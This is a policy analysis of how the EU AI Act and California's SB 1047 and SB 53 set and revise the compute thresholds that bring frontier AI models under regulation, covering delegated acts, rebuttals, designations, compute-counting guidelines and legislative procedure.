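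Three to six months is quick for the EU. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and even the Omnibus, which the institutions passed under heavy time pressure, took almost eight months. But the period in Article 97 starts only once the Commission has adopted an act, and the Commission can take as long as it likes to prepare one.

The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on it by about the start of November 2028, nine months before the period ends. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end.

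Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date specified in the decision, and does not undo delegated acts already in force. For example, if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament revoked the power a year later, the higher threshold would remain, and lowering it would require new legislation because the Commission could no longer do so.

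### Parallel powers

The Commission has similar powers to amend other parts of the Act, and Article 97 also applies to them. The two most relevant powers cover Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models as posing systemic risk, and Annex III, which lists high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The table gives the conditions for using each power, in the Act's 2024 wording.

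| Provision | What the Commission can change | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | Thresholds must reflect the state of the art |
| Article 52(4) | Criteria in Annex XIII | The change must specify or update the existing criteria |
| Article 7(1) | High-risk uses in Annex III, by adding or modifying them | The use must fall in an area already on the list and be at least as risky as the uses there |
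| Article 7(3) | High-risk uses in Annex III, by removing them | The use must no longer pose a significant risk, and overall protection must not fall |

The Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list only if it shows that people will be no less protected. It does not have to show this to raise the compute threshold, only that the new threshold reflects the state of the art. Raising the threshold can release dozens of models from the presumption at once.

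Annex XIII also contains a numerical threshold. One of its criteria is a model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access. That figure will also become outdated, though for different reasons than the compute threshold, and the Commission can update it under Article 52(4). If the Commission raises the compute threshold and mistakenly frees a model from the systemic-risk rules, it would use the annex's criteria to bring that model back under them.

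### What the Commission has done since 2025

In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states on updating the threshold at the 18 September meeting of the European AI Board, their advisory body on the Act. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its broader plans to simplify EU digital law because it could change the threshold independently. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision.

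The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November as part of its simplification plans, proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems and relieving smaller companies of some duties, but left the threshold for later. The lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold", Euronews (2025) reported. Parliament and Council also did not change Article 51 when they passed the Omnibus.

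An internal Commission document reported in February 2026 kept the revision of the systemic-risk threshold among the Commission's priorities but deferred further work on the qualitative criteria that supplement the threshold. The law firm newsletter Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), summarising press coverage of the document, lists the threshold revision as a priority, with a delegated act "tentatively scheduled for 2026". Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, includes the criteria for designating a model "with systemic risk" among the measures given lower priority, which refers to the qualitative criteria rather than the threshold. LexisNexis also separates the two items, and adds that it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting the deferred measures in 2026.

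All of these accounts rest on MLex's reporting of one internal document, which gives only a tentative date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by 9 April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months.

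Other parts of the February plan moved forward. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission also drafted procedures for enforcing the Act against AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute responded to the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

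There was no comparable public progress on the threshold. The AI Board met again on 18 November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the agenda, which included technological developments, AI literacy and the testing of autonomous vehicles, but does not mention revising the threshold. A meeting summary is weak evidence of what officials may be drafting, but the procedure in Article 97 is a firmer guide to timing. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in December 2026, the new threshold would take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, unless Parliament and Council both waived their right to object.

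### The case for waiting

One reason to wait is legal certainty. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A new threshold in the spring of 2026 would have changed the list of regulated models just as companies were preparing for enforcement.

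*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turned systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". If so, a fixed number is especially valuable because it is one of the few parts of the definition that a company can check against its own records.

Legal certainty is a better argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it. A lower threshold could impose new duties on models that companies had already trained and released, although the Commission could soften this with a later start date. A higher threshold would mainly relieve companies of duties, so few would object, even though some might have spent money on compliance they no longer needed.

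The Commission is also more likely to get good evidence now that it can enforce the rules. Since August it has been able to demand access to frontier models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Before it had these powers, anyone choosing a new threshold had to rely heavily on rough outside estimates of training compute.

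Events in 2026 have strengthened the case against the increase to 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommended. By Anthropic's account of its training compute, most of its frontier models would have escaped the presumption under that threshold, and the Commission would have had to establish their capabilities in some other way or designate them one by one. The Commission could hardly have foreseen this in 2025, so it deserves little credit for not raising the threshold then, but it would have less excuse for raising it now.

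### The case for acting

The Commission has few people to supervise a growing number of models. Stan puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or about two per staff member. Not all of those models are on the EU market or need close attention, but reviewing unremarkable models leaves staff less time for dangerous ones.

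A smaller increase, perhaps to 3 × 10^25, would reduce that work with less risk of exempting frontier models. The Commission would need reliable figures from developers to choose the number well. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their compute use. Without that capacity, a company just above a new threshold could report a figure just below it, and the Commission would struggle to prove the figure false.

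Models below the threshold also become more capable each year. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, a capability that took 10^25 operations when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 takes about 4 × 10^23 now. A threshold that low would cover many models of no interest to the regulator. Adding benchmarks would be more precise, and Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to do so.

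For this reason the Commission's order of priorities looks questionable. It planned to revise the threshold first and put off work on the qualitative criteria. If it raises the threshold before updating those criteria or adding benchmarks, it will release models from the systemic-risk category without a good way to identify those it should have kept. The case for adding benchmarks is stronger than the case for changing the threshold.

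Waiting also creates uncertainty. A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations for mid-2027 cannot know whether the presumption will apply when it releases the model. Even without changing the threshold, the Commission could reduce this uncertainty by announcing when it will decide and what evidence it will use.

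## Presumptions, designations and guidelines around the EU threshold

The Commission can change which models are subject to systemic-risk duties while leaving the threshold at 10^25. It can exempt a model above the threshold if the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name) shows that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. It can also designate a model below the threshold. It uses guidelines to set how companies count training compute and when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties.

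### Notification

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the current wording of the rule, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers usually know in advance that a model will pass the threshold, because they reserve chips long before a big training run.

For that reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for providers to estimate their compute before the main run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, because any later training it does counts towards the same total. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. Providers file it through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European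 Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model, and the duties date back to when the model qualified. The provider also risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Rebutting the presumption

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

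The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act requires for systemic risk. The European Commission confirms that this standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that would have been among the leaders in 2024 could be far behind them in 2027, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

Providers can use benchmark results as evidence, or forecasts of those results if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises them to describe anything else that affects the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. It considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 2 × 10^26. Safety measures do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a model trained to refuse dangerous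 requests still poses the risk and that the refusals are a way of managing it.

The standard of proof is demanding. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, but under the guidelines the Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. That phrase comes from the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms that also attaches a rebuttable presumption to numerical thresholds. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser should not be covered by that law even though they met its thresholds. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption, and the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in 2024.

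The AI Act's word "exceptionally", which implies that rebuttals should be rare, fits less well each year. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is about right, dozens of models are now above 10^25, and most of them cannot be among the most advanced. Accepting every argument that the definition supports would release most of these models from the class, and the Commission would in effect have raised the threshold without a delegated act. Insisting that rebuttals be rare would keep many models in the class that do not fit the Act's own definition.

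### A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 10,000 chips for 58 days, or about 5 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and the company expects to achieve 40% of that. The guidelines give a formula for this calculation:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute (C) is the number of chips (N) multiplied by the training time in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the share of that speed achieved (U). The result is 10,000 × 5,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^25 operations.

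The company settles the plan on 1 February 2027, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February. It forecasts that the finished model will score well below the leading models on every major benchmark, and it sends the forecast with the notification. Waiting for the actual scores would be risky, because Article 52 provides for arguments made with the notification and does not mention later arguments.

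Training starts on 1 March and passes 10^25 operations around 30 March. From then on the company has to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply whether or not the Commission has replied, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a reply.

The company should have a good case, since its model would be well behind the leaders and at only twice the threshold, but the case is weakened because the company can offer only forecasts. The outcome would be harder to predict if the model were mediocre overall but matched the leaders at finding software vulnerabilities, because neither Article 52 nor the guidelines explain how to weigh one strong capability against general weakness.

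If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end on the day the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further reinforcement learning brings the model close to the most advanced models. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Before refusing, the Commission sends the company a draft decision, and the company can see the file and respond. After a final refusal, the model stays in the class, and the company can sue in the General Court, normally within two months.

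Article 52(5) lets providers request a reassessment only if the Commission designated their model using the criteria in Annex XIII. A provider whose model entered the class through the compute presumption has no express right to ask again, and could still have the duties years later, when many better models are available. The Commission might agree to look again, but Article 52 does not require it to. This omission is strange because the law defines the class relative to the most advanced models.

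### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- number of parameters
- quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or indications of it such as cost, time and energy use
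- types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach among business users in the EU
- number of registered end users

Suppose a company uses distillation to train a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, and the model matches leading models at programming and science. The presumption would not apply, but the Commission could designate the model based on its benchmark results. The duties would start when the company learned of the decision. After six months, the company could request a reassessment, giving objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission kept the designation, the company could ask again six months later.

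A less capable model might also be designated because it is widely used. In its Q&A on the Act, the European Commission attributes systemic risk to the most advanced models at any given time and to "other models that have an equivalent impact". The company with the 2 × 10^25 model could therefore convince the Commission that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and still face designation after thousands of European businesses had adopted it. The company could object that the Act ties systemic risk to those capabilities.

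Designation is a good way to deal with distillation and other efficiency gains, but it takes a lot of work. Providers of models below 10^25 FLOP have no duty to notify the Commission, so officials have to find these models themselves, then test them and justify each decision. The Commission's small evaluation unit could probably handle a few such cases a year but not dozens.

### The 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models

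The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, without a numerical threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission added an indicative criterion that the model used more than 10^23 operations in training and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

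The criterion has exceptions. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 operations, meets it but is too narrow to be general-purpose. An unusually versatile model can still be general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 operations.

A recital in the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general enough. To convert this to compute, officials estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Their estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The model with the most parameters falls below 10^23, while the one with the fewest is above it because its developer trained it on about 11 times as much text. The criterion therefore doesn't quite match the recital it is based on.

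The Commission proposed 10^22 in its consultation draft in April 2025, then raised the figure to 10^23 in the version it published three months later. It explained that the models below 10^23 in its earlier examples did not represent those the Act was meant to cover, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research. Orrick, which compares the two versions in *EU Commission* (2025), expects the guidelines to evolve further. By contrast, a tenfold increase in the systemic-risk threshold would require a delegated act.

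### How to count training compute

The counting rules can also determine whether a model exceeds 10^25. The Act's preamble mentions pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but leaves the details open. The table shows how the guidelines fill them in for the systemic-risk threshold.

| Counts towards the total | Does not need to count |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety testing |
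| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for training and 3 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. It could avoid the presumption by publishing the synthetic data, because only the 8 × 10^24 operations used for training would then count.

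The exclusion of teacher models has larger effects. A student model trained with 10^24 operations is far below the threshold even if its teacher used 5 × 10^25. The European Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. If it removed the exclusion for teacher models, the student would be above the threshold without any change to the number in the Act.

The exclusion matters less when one company makes both models, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm blog post, concludes that smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the larger models they came from met the test. The same treatment does not extend to a student model that another company trains.

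Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.17 × 10^25, so good-faith estimates can put similar models on different sides of the threshold.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. Under the guidelines, it becomes one when its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties. Otherwise the company has only a provider's ordinary duties, which are largely limited to the modification.

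The European Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed compute threshold would have covered a modification to a large model and missed the same modification to a small one.

A modifier that does not know and cannot estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The table shows the example of a company that uses 4 × 10^24 operations to modify a model with systemic risk.

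| Compute of the original model | Can the modifier find or estimate it? | Cut-off | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | Yes | 6.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 2 × 10^25 | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26 | Yes | 10^26 | No |
| 3 × 10^26 | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

In the bottom row, the company modifies the model using little more than 1% of the original compute, but it takes on the strictest duties in the Act because the original developer kept its compute figure secret.

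The rule can also leave a model without a responsible provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. But 2 × 10^24 is less than a third of the original compute, so the second company does not become a provider. Probably neither company has to notify the Commission.

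Such cases should be rare for now. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach a third, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Legal force and revision

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base enforcement on its own interpretation. A company that disagrees with that interpretation may have to risk a fine to find out whether a court would also disagree.

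The guidelines constrain the Commission. In a 2005 judgment on cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment.

The European Commission can change the guidelines themselves much more easily. It can amend or withdraw them without a vote by Parliament or the Council when it considers this necessary in light of experience, technology, the market or court rulings. For the first version, it held a one-month public consultation from 22 April 2025, showed member states a draft on 30 June and published the guidelines on 18 July. It has invited outsiders to contribute to future reviews but has set no timetable for those reviews.

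CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes even less formal guidance, a list of frequently asked questions that the AI Office collected from webinars and consultations. The office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission has been able to decide on rebuttals and designations since August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a decision on either.

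A lack of public records of successful rebuttals would be weak evidence that no provider has rebutted the presumption, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not a list of models it has released from that class.

There is no sign of revised guidelines either. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has only the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026 but gives the same 10^23 figure, so the date is probably a mistake.

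The AI Office has at least begun to treat providers of models with systemic risk differently from other providers of general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It must therefore have had a working list of those providers by then. It also opened a channel where whistleblowers could report a model that its provider should have notified to the Office.

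### Gains and costs

Guidelines are the fastest way to adjust the law's scope, while rebuttal and designation are the most precise. If the Commission raised the threshold to 3 × 10^25, it would remove the presumption for all models below that figure, whether strong or weak. Accepting a rebuttal removes it for a single model, based on evidence about that model.

Case-by-case decisions make equal treatment harder. Two companies with equally capable models could get different decisions because one notified six months later, after the leading models had improved. Large companies can also pay for better evidence and lawyers. Competitors would struggle to spot inconsistent decisions, since much of the evidence is trade secrets.

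Outside checks on guidelines are also weak. Companies usually cannot ask a court to annul non-binding guidance. In 2018 the Court of Justice dismissed Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not binding. A company can challenge an individual decision that relies on the guidelines, but only after that decision is made.

Companies can also come to treat guidance as binding. A year after the Commission described its compute criterion for general-purpose models as indicative, Mayer Brown told clients that training compute "shall be used" to identify such models. Companies have good reason to read it that way, because the Commission both writes the guidance and enforces the Act. The risk is greatest for the 10^23 threshold, since the Act itself sets no figure for general-purpose models. It is lower for the systemic-risk threshold, because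 Parliament and Council wrote 10^25 into the Act and the Commission cannot replace it through guidelines.

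## California's move from agency rules to annual advice

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The next year, an early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's Attorney General, but legislators removed it before the final vote. Under the law they passed, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and only the legislature can make them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

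### SB 1047's definitions

The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 would have adjusted its coverage without agency action, because it also covered models likely to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 on common benchmarks. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, this test would have covered models trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations by 2027.

The test was flawed because no known model in 2024 had used 10^26 operations, so developers would have had to guess how well such a model would have performed.

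The Assembly repeatedly amended the bill after critics argued that it would stifle innovation, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. These changes removed the performance test. Amendments described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition starting in 2027, but the final text gave that job to the Government Operations Agency, the parent body of the Department of Technology.

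The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), in the enrolled version sent to the governor, would have combined the 10^26 threshold with the $100 million cost floor until 2027. It would also have applied to a new model made by fine-tuning a covered one using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

The agency would have had to issue regulations setting both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

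### What the agency could have changed

Accounts of this power differ. The California Legislature's summary in *SB 1047* describes yearly regulations to update the definition of "covered model", which suggests the agency could change any part of it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats the power as covering only the compute numbers. The enrolled text supports the narrower reading, because it directs the agency to update two compute thresholds and mentions no other part of the definition. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation, but otherwise only a new statute could have changed them.

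The fixed cost floor would also have limited how far the agency could lower the threshold. A newly trained model had to pass both tests, so the amount of compute that brought it under the law was the larger of two numbers:

effective threshold = max(T, F/p)

The agency could raise the compute threshold as far as the bill's purposes allowed, but lowering it below the amount of compute that $100 million could buy would have had no effect, because the bill also excluded models that fell below that cost floor. Suppose $100 million bought 5 × 10^25 operations in 2024, and the compute that a dollar buys grew by 50% a year. The same sum would buy about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 2027. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 that year would have changed nothing, because every model trained with less than 1.7 × 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million.

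This limit mattered because the bill required the updated thresholds to apply to models that posed a significant risk of causing critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Such a threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. The agency also had to consider how much compute had gone into covered models that seemed likely to cause such harm. That evidence would have come only from models already under the law, though the agency could have looked at others too.

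In his veto message, Newsom objected to a framework built around the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. He also wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 provided for annual updates, but they could not have met his main objection because the agency could change only the size threshold, not the use of size as the test.

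### The Attorney General's power in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that policymakers be able to update a threshold's value and replace the metric.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, amended SB 53 on 8 July 2025 to put many of the group's recommendations into law. The bill applied to a "large developer", at first defined as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, explains that the new definition could use model capabilities or a developer's finances instead of compute.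 Under SB 1047, the agency could not have replaced compute with these measures.

However, the draft let the Attorney General cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, turned out to pose substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to promptly report this to the legislature with a proposal, but could not regulate them without a new statute.

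Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Secure AI Project and its allies defended the power, arguing that it directly applied the working group's advice on adapting thresholds and that the boundary was a safeguard.

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing with technology trade groups, supported adaptability in principle but opposed this way of providing it. The groups made three main points:

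- The Attorney General lacked technical expertise and should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law.
- The Attorney General could respond to new evidence about large developers but not about small ones, so the law would adapt to only part of the science.
- The draft allowed annual regulations without requiring any, so the Attorney General could just as easily wait five years.

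The complaint about unfettered authority was overstated, because the draft limited which developers the Attorney General could cover and listed factors to weigh, and a separate state office reviews most Californian regulations before they take effect. The point about timing was right. The committee's analysis describes an obligation to update the definition from 2027, but the draft provided only that the Attorney General "may adopt regulations", whereas SB 1047 had imposed a duty.

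### Why the power disappeared

Amendments on 5 September 2025 replaced the Attorney General's power with an annual report by the Department of Technology. In its analysis for a hearing six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

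The committee does not say which opponents asked for the change to the updating power. The Chamber of Commerce coalition is the most likely influence, since it suggested in July that an annual review by a legislative committee might work better than rulemaking by the Attorney General, though it did not endorse that alternative. In September the coalition still opposed the bill unless amended, but the objections the committee quotes from its letter no longer include the power to update definitions.

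The amendments did not obviously bring more expertise to the updates. The Department of Technology's main job under existing law is to approve and oversee the state government's IT projects. It may know more about computing than the Attorney General's office, but neither had a record of studying frontier AI.

| Version | Who could change the definition | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | No decision needed | The performance test adjusted by itself |
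| SB 1047, final text | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Two compute numbers |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney General | The measure and the number, but only for well-resourced frontier developers |
| SB 53, as enacted | Legislature, after the department's advice | Anything |

### What the department reviews

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department each year to assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to update three definitions. It also specifies what each definition should cover.

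| Term | Current test | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates | Well-resourced frontier developers |

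SB 53's targets are relative because they require the department to track the leading models. SB 1047 would have required its agency to identify models that posed significant risk, however far behind the leading models they were.

Each test can also become a poor measure of what it was meant to capture. A company that trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and then stopped training large models would still be a frontier developer in 2030. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales is well-resourced by ordinary standards, but it isn't a large frontier developer. Unlike the dollar amounts in SB 1047, the $500 million revenue threshold isn't adjusted for inflation, so it becomes slightly stricter every year.

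The July draft would have required the Attorney General to warn the legislature promptly if smaller or less advanced developers posed catastrophic risk. Section 22757.14 gives the department no such duty, even though the legislature's findings acknowledge that such developers may one day need legislation. The department could still raise the problem in its report, but its three targets lead it to focus on other matters.

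### Where the factors conflict

The department must weigh similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, as well as input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider how early and how easily developers can determine whether a definition applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

The section's opening sentence requires definitions that "accurately reflect technological developments", but accuracy is not one of the five factors, and several of them work against it.

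The clearest conflict is over whether developers can determine early that the law covers them. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, partly on the outputs of a much larger model, and it turns out to match the best models available. A test based on benchmark scores would cover this model, which the present definition leaves out. But the developer could not be sure of the scores until after training, too late to plan for the law's requirements.

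A measure that developers can determine early may be hard for outsiders to verify. A developer knows its planned compute before training starts, but outsiders usually have to rely on rough estimates. Benchmark scores aren't known before training, but anyone with access to a released model can test it. The table compares three definitions that the department could recommend.

| Possible test | Can the developer know in advance? | Can outsiders check? | Does it cover highly efficient models? |
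|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | Only roughly, without the developer's records | Some of them |
| A minimum benchmark score | Only by forecasting | Yes, after release | Yes |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | Not reliably, because rivals keep their compute secret | Only roughly | Often not |

Combining the first two tests would probably cover the frontier best, but it would be less simple. Section 22757.14 does not rank the factors, so the department would have to decide how much simplicity to give up.

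The department only has to take international thresholds into account, but it "shall align" with a definition in a federal law or regulation to the extent that this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations and a federal official later raised it to 10^27, the department would have to decide whether the higher threshold still served those purposes. The department could reasonably conclude that it did not, since Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations. A federal law might also override California's statute, and the department's recommendation would then hardly matter.

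### The first review

For its first report, the California Department of Technology said it would review only comments submitted through its online form before 1 June 2026. Anyone could comment on any of the three definitions. The department planned information sessions about the process and said it might publish every response with the sender's name.

The department also told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information. This makes the process more open but excludes some of the most useful evidence. The department needs developers' training compute figures to judge whether 10^26 is still the right threshold, but developers treat those figures as trade secrets, and the section gives the department no power to demand them.

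Anthropic's statement about its training compute came in December, six months after comments closed. The department can still use the statement, because the department must assess recent evidence as well as the comments it receives. The statement gives the department good reason to recommend a lower threshold or another measure.

As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published its report. California's tracker, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed in August and lists a report due every January through 2039.

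Two other reports under SB 53 are due from 2027, one summarising the safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed and the other summarising reports from whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar co-wrote, describes gathering such evidence for future policy as a central aim of the law. But developers must report incidents only for frontier models, and whistleblower protection covers only employees of frontier developers. The legislature will therefore learn much more about the models its definition covers than about those it misses.

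### From recommendation to statute

The department sends its report to the legislature, which does not have to hold a hearing, vote or reply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a change takes effect only if the legislature adopts it.

Suppose the department recommends a threshold of 3 × 10^25 on 1 January 2027. A legislator would have to introduce a bill, usually by late February, and the state constitution normally bars action on it for 30 days. The bill would then have to pass through committees and a floor vote in each house before the legislature finishes for the year in September. Newsom's term ends in January, so his successor would have until about mid-October to sign or veto it. An ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

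By then, 19 months would have passed since the department stopped taking comments. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen almost sixfold in the meantime.

The legislature can act quickly. SB 53's rules for AI developers first appeared in the amendments of 8 July 2025, Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, less than six months after the rules first appeared. This speed left less time for scrutiny. In September, the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on amendments printed only days earlier, which included the switch from rulemaking to advice.

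An agency might not have been much quicker. Under California's ordinary procedure, an agency that proposed a new threshold on 1 February 2027 would take comments for 45 days and then answer them. If it submitted the final rule on 1 June, the state's Office of Administrative Law would have 30 working days to review it. The California Legislature's *SB 1204* lists six grounds for that review, including necessity, legal authority and clarity. A rule approved in July would normally take effect on 1 October, only three months before the new statute. Under SB 1047, the Board of Frontier Models would also have had to approve the rule.

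The greater difference is how many people must agree. A statute needs a legislator to sponsor it, majorities in both houses and the governor's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of those points just by delaying it.

### New York and Illinois

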